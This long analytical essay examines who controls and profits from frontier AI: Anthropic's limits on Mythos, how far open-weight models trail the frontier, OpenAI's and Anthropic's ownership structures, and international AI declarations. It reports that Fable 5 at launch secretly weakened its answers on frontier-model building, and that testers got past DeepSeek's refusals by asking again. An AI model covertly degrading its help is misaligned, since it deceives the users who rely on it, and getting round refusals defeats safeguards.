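- Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and payments between banks, with up to 25 users each. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

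Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to security teams in the US public sector on 30 November, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

### The safety case for holding back

A model that can find security flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for criminals. If everyone gets the model on the same day, defenders have to find and repair every flaw, while attackers need only one that is still unrepaired. Giving defenders the model first lets them start early. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted this reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, a blog post from the day of the announcement.

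Later evidence strengthened the case. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment with the Firefox browser, whose developers publish repairs to the code before users receive them in an update. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the user. Attackers can therefore exploit flaws that defenders have already found, even without the best model.

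The head start is temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. Holding Mythos back was therefore useful mainly if defenders fixed their software in the meantime.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI article, compared Anthropic's announcement with OpenAI's in 2019, when OpenAI publicised GPT-2's ability to write plausible text but withheld the model as too dangerous. OpenAI released the full weights nine months later, and society adjusted to much stronger models. The April restriction on Mythos was justified on the evidence available, because Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, whereas the danger from GPT-2 was mostly a prediction. The comparison is still a fair warning that such announcements are also good publicity.

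### Telling caution from advantage

A company that withholds a dangerous model also keeps it from competitors, whatever its motive. Four questions help to distinguish a safety restriction from a commercial advantage. The table applies them to Glasswing, the verification programme that followed, and the limit on Fable 5's help with building frontier models.

| Question | Glasswing, April to June 2026 | Verification programme, October 2026 | Limit on building frontier models |
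|---|---|---|---|
| Are the criteria public? | In general terms | In detail | The blocked topics are public |
| Does the restriction lapse? | After nine weeks for most abilities, but not for hacking | No end date | No end date |
| Does it bind the developer's own use? | No | No | No |
| Does an outsider decide? | No, though Anthropic worked with the US government | Only at the top level, jointly with Anthropic | No |

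The verification programme is a clear improvement on Glasswing because applicants can find out what they need to qualify and can reapply seven days after a rejection. Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. The US government's role adds a decision-maker from outside the company, but one that does not answer to users in other countries.

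The developer's own use is harder to judge. A company can supervise its staff much more closely than millions of customers, so it can reasonably give them abilities that it withholds from the public, but those abilities may be commercially valuable. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of its own drug design work about tenfold, and that nine of 14 protein targets had yielded strong candidates, which it was investigating. Meanwhile, a drug company using Fable 5 got an older model's answers to most biology questions. Anthropic had a serious safety reason, since Mythos-class models had also done well on a test of designing virus shells for gene therapy, a skill that could help someone make a dangerous virus. It promised some outside researchers access within weeks, and by November life science organisations could apply for Mythos, but Anthropic still had a head start in a field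 where some of its customers work.

The limit on building frontier models does worst on these tests. At launch, Fable 5 weakened its answers on the subject without notifying users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the protests that followed within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Anthropic apologised the next day. The limit now works like the others, by switching openly to an Opus model.

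Making the limit visible ended the deception but did not answer Howard's objection. Anthropic's system card gives two reasons for the limit. The first, that faster AI development may be dangerous in itself, applies equally to Anthropic's own research. The second, that competitors might build similar models without adequate safeguards, could justify an exception for Anthropic if its safeguards are better, but Anthropic makes that judgement itself. An independent body could make it more credibly, and could also require Anthropic to limit its own use.

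Anthropic expected the limit on AI development to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. That figure is a good measure of inconvenience but not of concentration, because few people build training systems for large models, and they are the ones who could become independent developers. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, thought Anthropic was entitled to block requests about hacking and biology, but saw the limit on AI development as a way to entrench its lead. He asked why Anthropic did not visibly switch to a weaker model instead, which it soon started doing.

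### How far behind open weights are

Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it can no longer choose who gets that model. How much capability this spreads depends partly on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI measured the gap for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months. The average difference on Epoch's index was eight points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11.

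The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated its estimates many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the frontier model's, the lag is six months. An earlier Epoch analysis found an average lag of three months and about seven points from January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap seems to have grown slightly.

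Estimates of the lag in hacking ability are similar or somewhat longer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

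The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and concluded that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. In October 2026 Epoch AI put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. AISI had earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months, but the two organisations used different tests, so the figures do not show that the gap had widened.

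Open models were also cheaper. AISI calculated that one long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. For many buyers, a much cheaper model that is several months old is the better choice.

### Why the best open models are Chinese

The leading open models of early 2026 came from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 140.8.

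The Chinese developers reached this level with far less compute than the leaders. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026 and scored 148.2. GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, scored 150.0, and the uncertainty intervals of the two scores overlap. Training GPT-5 took roughly 11 times as much compute, though Epoch calls that estimate speculative. A developer without one of the world's largest data centres can therefore get close to last year's frontier.

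Followers have some advantages over leaders. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, explains that US laboratories pay enormous sums for new training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and that followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. Copying the answers of stronger models also helps, but he thinks people overestimate its importance. Both methods depend on somebody else having gone first, so a country or company that catches up this way gains real capability but cannot lead. Lambert also expects open models to struggle more in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where training data is more private than computer code.

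### What "open" leaves closed

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that publishing a model does little on its own to spread power over AI. They accepted that openness lets people inspect, reuse and build on a model. But making a competitive model also takes data, compute, skilled labour and software tools, and reaching users takes a distribution network. A few large companies dominate these. The article also pointed to older open-source projects that large technology companies had turned to their own advantage.

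People who build or study open models have argued the opposite, though not always in direct reply. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that open weights lower barriers for new companies and let more people influence how AI develops. The organisations involved include Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which publishes open models and so has an interest in the conclusion. Giandana Gigena (2026), writing for the digital rights group Access Now in *Openness in AI development*, argues that openness can give people more agency over AI. AISI, which doesn't sell models, notes that open models give users a dependable base that the provider can't change or withdraw.

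The two sides disagree mainly about whether being able to run and change a finished model amounts to power. Tse and colleagues concede that most "open" releases leave out the training data and process, and that running and adapting the largest models takes substantial compute and expertise. Widder and colleagues concede that users can build on the models.

Published weights give users the power to refuse a provider's terms. Several American hosting companies, including Together and Fireworks, run the same Chinese models, so a customer who rejects one company's terms can move to another without changing models. But published weights do not let users build the next model, and no developer is obliged to publish that model's weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, but Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's API. Alibaba published the weights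 of a large Qwen model in July 2025 and has since kept some of its strongest models closed. If a developer stops publishing new weights, users can keep those they have already downloaded, but the old model falls behind newer ones.

The rise of the Chinese developers is a partial answer to Widder and colleagues, because it shows that several companies outside the dominant US group can train competitive models. However, they gained that ability by building their own laboratories and training systems, so their success doesn't show that someone can gain it just by downloading a model.

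Openness also makes safety harder. Users can remove safeguards from an open model, and the developer cannot repair every copy or see how people use it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. But defenders can also run such models on their own machines. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks such systems could stop millions more attacks. A critic in the same article calls this overstated because attackers change tactics within a week, faster than hospitals can.

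Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk" but suggested safety tests for all powerful models, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Such tests would be fairer than a rule aimed only at open models, because that rule would protect the companies that sell closed ones. US policy is currently more lenient toward open models, as the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly do not yet cover them.

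### Using release lag as an indicator

A lag in months is easy to understand but can hide a growing lead. The difference in ability also depends on how fast the frontier moves:

gap in points = lag in months × frontier progress in points per month

Epoch's average gap of eight points and average lag of four months imply progress of two points a month. If progress doubled to four points a month and open models stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to sixteen points. To keep it at eight, open-weight developers would have to halve their lag to two months. METR estimates that Anthropic has already roughly doubled its pace on some tasks.

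The figure of two points a month is uncertain. Epoch compares the eight-point gap with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, and that implies progress of only about one point a month. Part of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's generous definition of catching up, which shortens the lag without reducing the gap in points. The stricter definition gives a lag of six months, which implies 1.3 points a month.

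A breakthrough also affects the lag in months differently from the gap in points. Suppose an open model is level with the frontier on Monday, and on Tuesday a company releases a model that scores ten points higher. The gap immediately becomes ten points, but on Wednesday the lag is only a day or two. The lag then grows by a day every day until an open model catches up, so a short lag soon after a big release is weak evidence that capability is spreading.

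The indicator must also specify a recipient and an ability. The table shows how long different groups waited for the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview or a similar model, leaving aside the cut-off in June.

| Recipient | What they got | Date in 2026 | Days after the first partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 partners | Mythos Preview | 7 April | 0 |
| About 150 more organisations | The same, once they met security requirements | Invited by 2 June | At least 56 |
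| The paying public | Fable 5, without its full abilities in hacking and biology | 9 June | 63 |
| Verified security professionals | Mythos 5.1, by application | By 6 October | At most 182 |

Anthropic could accurately claim a lag of nine weeks for most tasks, while an independent security researcher who was not a Glasswing partner may have waited almost six months for Mythos. Even then, the researcher could use it only for defensive work, because Anthropic lets only organisations apply for help with developing attacks. Eliminating the lag would still spread only the use of the model, because everyone in the table needs Anthropic's permission to use it. A shorter lag for open weights would also spread part of the capability. The best evidence of real distribution would be a shrinking gap, in both months and points, between the frontier and models that independent developers train themselves.

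### What the public data miss

Every published estimate of the lag between training a model and releasing it starts counting too late. Lambert estimated that Anthropic waited more than two months after training before it sold a Mythos-class model to the public, but he counted from the announcement in April, which he called an imperfect measure. Anthropic's staff had the model before then, so the true lag was longer.

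Epoch can only rank models with enough public test results, which excludes most unreleased ones. If a company kept its best model secret for a year, the measured gap between open and closed models could shrink while the real gap grew. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus on the public ones, so Epoch thinks its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low.

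Information about selected partners is also incomplete. Anthropic named the eleven outside launch partners but gave only approximate numbers for most of the others. Outsiders can check the criteria, but without figures on how many organisations applied for access and how many Anthropic refused, they can't check whether it applied the criteria evenly.

Developers could provide much of this missing information by publishing four dates for each model: the end of training, the first use by staff, the first use by partners and the public release. If immediate publication would help competitors, they could give the dates to an independent auditor first. Even if published a year late, the dates would show whether the time between first use by staff and public release was getting longer.

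## Sharing the proceeds while keeping the votes

People who wait months for a model, or never use one, could still receive some of the money it earns. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set aside stock worth tens of billions of dollars for public purposes. Neither company gives the people who are supposed to benefit a vote on how it is run.

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on a company's money and a vote on who runs the company, but a company can separate the two. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of her shares has ten votes while every other share has one. She has 100 of the 190 votes, a majority, but receives only 10% of any dividend. A company can also issue shares with no votes, or a single share that has votes but no claim on money.

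Trusts and foundations separate money from decisions in another way. In a trust, trustees hold property and make decisions about it for other people's benefit. A foundation has no owners, and its directors often choose their own successors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark has about 77% of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk but only about 28% of its capital. Such arrangements can protect a company's purpose from investors who want quick returns, but they also make it harder for anyone else to challenge its managers.

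### OpenAI from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. It had no shareholders, its donors had no claim on its income, and its directors made the decisions. By 2019 it wanted more money than donors would give, so it created a company that could take investment but remained under the control of the nonprofit's board. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Investors also had to accept that OpenAI's Charter took priority over their returns.

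Microsoft eventually committed about $13 billion to OpenAI without getting a vote on its board. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had lost their seats. The directors had every formal vote, but the employees and Microsoft could have left them in charge of an almost empty company. Acemoglu and Robinson call this kind of informal power *de facto* power.

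OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Jennings could intervene because Delaware law makes the attorney general, whom about a million Delawareans elect, the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity".

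The recapitalisation took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Ordinary shares replaced the capped claims. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of them and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest. Jennings did not object, in return for several commitments:

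- The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be people who were not on the PBC's board.
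- The Foundation has access to the PBC's research, intellectual property and models.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, a law firm's summary, credits both states' attorneys general with securing those commitments. Their intervention is strong evidence that an outsider with legal power can change who controls a frontier developer. But it kept the nonprofit in control and did not give the public any new control. There is also little separation between the boards. If only two of the Foundation's directors stay off the PBC's board, the others can appoint themselves to the board of the company they oversee. The PBC's directors are also usually allowed to consider shareholders' interests when they set prices or choose which countries to serve.

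The PBC also agreed to follow the principles in the Charter, which may explain why OpenAI left the Charter on its website after Altman published new principles.

Microsoft's stake is slightly larger than the Foundation's, but only the Foundation appoints the board (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*). Microsoft secured other advantages by contract. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Fortune (2025) reported that, until 2030 or the verified arrival of AGI, whichever comes first, Microsoft also keeps its rights to the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models. A party without votes can therefore still acquire part of a company's capability.

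### What the cap and the stake would pay

A simplified case shows how the change affected the nonprofit's money. Suppose investors put in 1 unit and the company eventually pays out R units in total. If investors' returns are capped at 100 units, the nonprofit receives R − 100, or nothing if R is below 100. With a 26% stake, it receives 0.26R.

| Total return (multiple of the investment) | To the nonprofit under the cap | To the nonprofit with a 26% stake |
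|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 26 |
| 135 | 35 | 35 |
| 200 | 100 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 260 |

The stake and the cap pay the same when R − 100 = 0.26R, so R = 100 / 0.74, or about 135. The stake pays more below that value, while the cap pays more above it, by an amount that grows without limit as R rises.

This assumes a single round of investment, a cap that never changes, the same total return under both arrangements and no new shares that would shrink the 26%. Changing these assumptions moves the crossing point a long way. With an average cap of 10 times the investment, closer to what OpenAI had planned for later investors, the nonprofit gets more under the cap than from the 26% stake once the return passes 13.5 times. But *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would reach 1,000 times in about 13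 years, and the nonprofit would then get nothing from a return of 1,000 times.

The best financial argument for removing the cap is that investors would put in more money, so the total return might also be larger. This argument is stronger for moderate success than for large success. If the capped company would have returned 200, the uncapped one has to return only 385 for the Foundation to be as well off, but if the capped company would have returned 1,000, the uncapped one has to return about 3,460.

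The Foundation also has rights to more shares when the company reaches a valuation milestone, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), OpenAI's announcement of the recapitalisation. OpenAI described the milestone as a more than tenfold rise in the share price after 15 years. *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) valued those rights at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, and the Foundation's equity at $140.2 billion. If the equity was still 26% of the company, the two together were worth about 31%. The rights restore some of the nonprofit's share of extreme success, but the Foundation would need 90% of the company to match its share under the cap at a 1,000-fold return.

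The cap would have given the nonprofit little or nothing if OpenAI had become an ordinary profitable software company, and almost everything if AI had produced wealth on the scale OpenAI talked about. Only someone who doubted OpenAI's forecasts should therefore have preferred the stake to the cap.

### What the Foundation does with its money

The Foundation holds $167 billion, making it the largest US charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 0.02% of its holdings. That percentage is a harsh measure because the Foundation received its new stake only two months before the year ended. Giving has since risen sharply. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *New York Times*, says the Foundation committed $1 billion in new grants over the previous eight months and has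 already paid several hundred million dollars.

Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) reports that the Foundation has committed $25 billion to health and AI safety. Spending that at $1 billion every eight months would take almost 17 years. US law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be over $8 billion for a foundation of this size. But OpenAI's nonprofit has filed as a public charity, which has no such minimum. Most of its wealth is stock in a company that has not yet gone public, so it cannot quickly turn all of it into grants.

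If the Foundation spends the $25 billion well, many people could live longer. That would be a large benefit from AI's proceeds, but the Foundation's directors would still choose the causes, and grant recipients have no say over OpenAI's models.

### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. According to Ruwitch (2026), he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, both men to be removed from their posts, and the for-profit company to be dismantled. The full payment would have nearly doubled the Foundation's wealth.

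The nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May 2026. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that Musk had filed four years after his last contribution. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* emphasizes that the jury did not reject his argument on its merits. It also reports that OpenAI's lawyers called the case a tactic to slow a competitor, since Musk owns an AI company.

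OpenAI won, but the court never decided whether its leaders had misused charitable donations or broken promises. Few people can bring such a claim. Musk could argue that he had given money on particular terms, but a member of the public who has only read that AI will benefit everyone has no comparable claim, so enforcement falls mainly to the attorneys general. Even a complete victory for Musk would have moved money and changed the managers without giving the public any votes.

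### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic separates money from votes more elaborately than OpenAI. It calls its governance structure "novel" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The company has five classes of stock, three of which have no claim on money.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on money | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
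| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | No | 50.1% on general shareholder matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the single Class F share, so any four of them can control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the votes of the public's Class A shares. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. Until then, new stock cannot dilute its 50.1% of the votes.

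*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. At the offering price of $83 a share, the pledges together are worth about $112 billion. The Public Benefit Fund has another 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, worth $70 billion at that price.

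These figures imply that the seven founders own about 10% of Anthropic. If they honour the pledge, they will own about 2%, and the Class F share will still cast 50.1% of the votes. They could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how that share votes. Giving away most of an enormous fortune would be remarkably generous, but it would not change who controls Anthropic.

Investors bought the public shares on these terms. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reports that the November offering raised $93.5 billion and that index funds might buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. Many people with a pension will therefore own a little of Anthropic, which spreads the proceeds beyond a few wealthy backers, but only to people with savings. Anthropic warned buyers that they would generally be unable to affect any shareholder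 vote "regardless of how they vote".

One good argument for this structure is that a company whose investors could replace its board might find it harder to delay a profitable but dangerous model. The structure need not hurt investors either. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter on US technology companies that have gone public since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with more than one class of stock did about 19 percentage points better than similar companies, while those with a single class did 2.4 points worse. This may be partly because the most promising companies can insist on unequal votes.

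### How much the trust can decide

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main check on the founders. Its trustees should have no financial interest in Anthropic. Four of the five seats are filled, one by Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The trustees choose the majority of the board, but according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), they have no authority over daily management or strategy.

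The trust's right to choose a majority of directors did not always give its appointees a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board in early October, before the public offering, when the trust had filled three of its four seats and shareholders had filled all three of theirs. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so a single vacancy gave him the deciding vote whenever the two groups disagreed.

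*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust under conditions Anthropic had not published. Critics worried then that investors would remove the trust if it got in the way of profit. The founders' 50.1% makes this less likely, because outside investors can no longer win a general vote without them. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

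The trust still distributes some control, since it gives real powers to people who are neither founders nor investors. It would distribute more if the founders and employees could not overrule it. The best evidence that it limits the founders' control would be a case in which the trustees replaced a director against the founders' wishes and the decision stood. The trust does not give the public control, because its trustees elect their own successors.

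### Proposals to pay everyone

OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's fund depend on how those two companies chose to organise themselves, but other proposals would apply to any company that became extremely rich. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, suggested that AI companies sign a binding agreement to donate part of any profit that is very large compared with the world economy. Its illustrative schedule applies higher rates to higher bands of profit, as income tax does. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of any above that.

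World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. A company with $1.5 trillion in profit would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1,080 billion and $60 billion on the last $300 billion. It would owe $70.8 billion in total, which is under 5% of its profit and about $9 for each person on Earth. A company with $200 billion in profit would owe $0.8 billion.

Companies can agree to the proposal at little expected cost while none of them knows who will win, and the winner is bound later. But signing would be weak evidence of a company's intentions, since one that expects no windfall loses nothing by signing. No leading AI developer is publicly known to have adopted the clause. If one did, the other parties to the contract could sue for payment, but the company would have strong reasons to shift profits into subsidiaries or dispute how profits are measured.

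In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed a public wealth fund, which would own assets on behalf of citizens. Large US companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, a tax on private land would add cash, and every adult citizen would receive a yearly payment in money and shares. OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund in a policy paper in April 2026, but Congress has not created one. Altman's version might eventually give citizens votes as well as money, depending on which shares the companies handed over. If Anthropic handed over Class A stock, a fund that came to own every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the votes.

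The US government has already accepted a similar separation of proceeds from votes. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Taxpayers gain if the shares rise, but the government gave up most of the influence a shareholder that large would normally have. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, by contrast, votes at the shareholder meetings of companies it invests in and publishes its votes.

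Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and has paid residents a share of the returns every year since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital, but not the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which cut it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022 per person. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the state owes residents no dividend until the legislature appropriates the money. Residents could at least vote against the politicians responsible, and Walker did not win a second term.

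In 2024 Altman suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone might one day receive a slice of an AI system's computing power to use, resell or donate. A slice that people can resell is much like money, and using it means running the company's model on the company's chips. Existing schemes are far smaller. A pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, for example, has given researchers computing time since 2024, partly on machines donated by companies. Recipients apply for a fixed allocation, and the funders can end the programme.

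Ordinary taxation differs from most of these arrangements because companies and their founders cannot cancel it, whereas a company can stop making grants and founders can put off a donation. A legislature can cancel a tax, and it answers only to its own voters, so taxes on American AI companies would not by themselves pay anyone in Kenya or Bangladesh.

### Claims against votes

The indicator for this mechanism is a table showing who is paid, who decides what the company or fund does, who can amend the arrangement, and who can sue if it fails.

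Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue over how directors balance the public purpose against profit only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the offering price, $2 million was about 24,000 Anthropic shares. The law gives no such right to the people the public purpose is supposed to help.

| Arrangement | Who is paid | Who decides | Who can amend it | Who can sue |
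|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with capped profits, 2019–2025 | Investors and employees up to their caps, then the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | The board, with investors' consent where contracts require it | Attorneys general; investors under their contracts |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | Shareholders, including the Foundation, which makes grants | Directors whom the Foundation appoints | OpenAI's boards, after notifying Delaware's attorney general of major changes | Attorneys general; shareholders with at least 2% |
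| Anthropic's shares | Holders of Classes A and N | Directors whom the trust and the founders elect | The founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz | Shareholders with $2 million of stock |
| Anthropic founders' 80% pledge | Recipients the founders choose | Each founder | Each founder, unless a contract prevents it | Probably nobody without such a contract |
| Windfall clause (not adopted) | Recipients named in the agreement | The company | The parties to the agreement | The parties to the agreement |
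| US stake in Intel | The US government | Intel's board | Intel and the US government | The US government, under its contract |
| Alaska's dividend | Eligible residents | The legislature and governor | The legislature and governor | Residents, but only for money already appropriated |

Alaska is the only case where the people who receive the money also choose the people who make the decisions. Among the AI arrangements, OpenAI's Foundation comes closest, since it both owns shares and appoints the directors. But the public that its grants are meant to benefit has no part in choosing the Foundation's board.

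The amounts in the first column can grow without changing the other columns. OpenAI could raise its grants a hundredfold, and the distribution would still be nominal. The distribution would begin to be real if the Foundation let an outside body choose some of its directors and could not revoke that right on its own. Anthropic would have to change more than its Public Benefit Fund, because even if it gave the fund's shares ordinary votes, they would fall under the 49.9% limit with the other Class A shares.

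## Promises of shared AI benefits between states

Kenyans can't vote on how the United States taxes its AI companies, so their share of AI's benefits depends partly on what governments promise one another. Kenya's government has endorsed two such promises, at AI summits in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Neither promise specifies an amount of money or a deadline for providing anything.

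### What the texts commit governments to

The verbs in a diplomatic text show how much its signatories agreed to do. A state that "undertakes" to build something has committed to building it, while one that "takes note" of a plan has acknowledged that the plan exists, without necessarily endorsing it.

The Paris participants listed "avoiding market concentration" among their priorities but attached no measure to it. The strongest verb in their statement is "launched", which refers to a platform to support public-interest AI with data, computing power, training and finance. Current AI, the foundation that grew out of this plan, announced $400 million in initial funding and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. The Paris meeting therefore led to some funding, although the statement obliged nobody to pay it. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 states, the European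 Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counts 61 countries and notes that the United States and Britain did not sign.

Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and Russia. The AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. In the text, the participants take note of things six times and use the word "voluntary" ten times. The item closest to sharing capability is a charter on access to the basic resources for AI, which they took note of as a "voluntary and non-binding framework". The United States may have had several reasons for signing in New Delhi but not in Paris. Still, rivals such as the United States, China and Russia can all endorse this text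 without changing their plans, so their endorsements reveal little about what they plan to do.

The large sums that featured at the New Delhi summit were investment in India, not a fund for the other signatories, and investors normally expect to own what they pay for. The headline of Nolan (2026), *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, gives a figure of $200 billion. India's technology minister put the infrastructure investment his country had secured at over $250 billion, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*.

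The table also includes two UN processes. The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, in September 2024. The compact led to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

| Text | Who backed it | Main verbs | Money in the text | Deadline in the text | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact, clause on AI funding | UN General Assembly | "request" | None | Funding options within a year | A report on funding options |
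| Paris statement | About 60 states, the EU, the African Union Commission | "launched", "recognize" | None | None | A foundation with $400 million in announced funding |
| New Delhi declaration | 87 states, the EU, a UN fund | "take note", "recognize" | None | None | Voluntary guides and platforms |
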